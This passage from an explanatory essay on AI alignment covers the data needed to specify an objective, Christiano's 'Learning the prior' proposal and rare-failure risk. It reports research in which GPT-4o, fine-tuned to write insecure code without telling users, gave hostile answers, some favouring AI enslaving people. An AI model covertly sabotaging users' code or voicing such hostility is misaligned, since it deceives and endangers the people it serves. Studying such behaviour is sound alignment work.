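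Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot get past this limit. That is right if each task has a new target, because feedback about other tasks doesn't reveal it. But if the target stays the same, answers to different questions can each add information about it. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so a thousand choices could convey up to a thousand bits. They will convey much less if the people choosing all overlook the same things.

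### Pointing to a concept the learner already has

A designer may be able to pick out her goal from concepts an AI system already has, instead of describing it. If the system has a million concepts and one of them is what she means, identifying it takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If the system already assigns her meaning a probability of one in 1,000, ten bits are enough.

This is compatible with a very large bound on the objective as a whole. Suppose the system builds r̂ from its data D and a message of k bits. By the chain rule and the message-length bound,

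I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(r*; D) + k.

A safe objective might need billions of bits of information about what people want, but human text could supply nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues' theorem limits the total, and the designer has to supply only what the data lack.

The figure of 20 bits assumes that the designer and the system share a numbered list of concepts. In practice, the designer indicates a concept with words or examples, which can fit more than one. Suppose she wants the system to do what is good for patients, but it also has the concept of what a doctor would approve of. If the two concepts disagree in one case in 10,000, she has only a 63 percent chance of seeing a disagreement in 10,000 random cases. If she can find a case where they disagree, that one example may be enough to show which concept she means. But if they disagree only in cases where doctors can't tell what is good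 for the patient, no number of examples labelled by doctors will help.

Recent experiments show that a fairly small amount of training can change a language model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some in favour of AI enslaving people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect was much weaker when they used only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the training equally long.

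Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later traced much of the change to a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona" (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They needed only a few hundred good examples to restore the model's normal behaviour. The 2026 experiment that strengthened unwanted traits just by selecting ordinary pairs of answers is consistent with these findings.

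These results support the argument that pointing a model at something it already knows takes little data. Six thousand pieces of code could hardly teach a model what hostility is, so the training must have drawn on something the model had already learned. But nobody had asked for hostility. The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the model's inductive bias largely determined how the training generalised. When Betley and colleagues kept the code the same but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the hostility did not appear.

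The teacher who used a false example to teach the slope of a line had the same problem, because she had to know how her learner would interpret the example. A designer can change a system's goal with few examples, but she can't know which goal she has given it without evidence about how it generalises.

### Putting human judgement into the prior

A designer might want to use human judgement, rather than rely on a network's quirks, to choose between generalisations that fit the data equally well. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposes a way to do this for systems that have seen far more data than any person could read.

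Suppose the engineer has a small archive and a long list of questions about the future. She could pay people to study the archive and answer a random sample of the questions, then train a network on their answers to predict how they would answer the rest. The network would only have to handle questions like the ones it trained on. People would do the harder part of working out what the past implies about the future.

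This fails when the archive has billions of records. Christiano therefore adds a short text, Z, that sums up background knowledge, such as a few forecasting rules and some estimates. People judge how plausible Z is, which gives a prior probability. They also look at single records and forecast the outcome y from the circumstances x, on the assumption that Z is true. A network f learns to imitate those forecasts, and a search looks for the text that maximises

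log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z),

where the sum covers the whole archive. The best text is thus one that people find plausible and that, when people reason from it, predicts the past well. The system then uses it to answer the new questions. No person ever has to consider more than one record at a time.

For example, suppose people give one text a prior of one in ten and a stranger one a prior of one in a million. The stranger text is preferred only if its forecasts save more than 16.6 bits over the archive compared with the other text's. With 10,000 days of records, that is less than 0.002 bits per day, so even a small average advantage in forecasting can outweigh people's first impressions. If both texts fit the past equally well but disagree about the future, people's judgement determines which one is preferred.

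Christiano describes two main difficulties. First, the search may be much harder than training a network directly on the archive, because it has to find a good text while also training a network whose forecasts depend on that text. Second, the forecasts would be "human-level" only in a limited sense. They might be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on the archive, and an ordinary network trained on the whole archive might do better than either.

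To get past human level, Christiano suggests letting Z grow into a library that no person reads. Two AI systems would debate what the library implies about a question, quoting short passages from it to a human judge. Another network could generate any page on request, so nobody would have to write the library out. This depends on debate working well, which Christiano does not claim to have shown. In a later comment on the post, Christiano doubted that such a large compression would work and thought that Z might have to look much like the weights of a neural network. People would then have to judge how plausible Z is without being able to read it easily.

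Other comments discuss rare failures. Suppose a network has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a disastrous answer to any question. If it trains on 1,000 human answers and then answers 10,000 new questions, it has a 90 percent chance of giving no disastrous answers during training and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the proposal ensures good answers only on average, and that designers would need another method to prevent failures too rare to appear in training.
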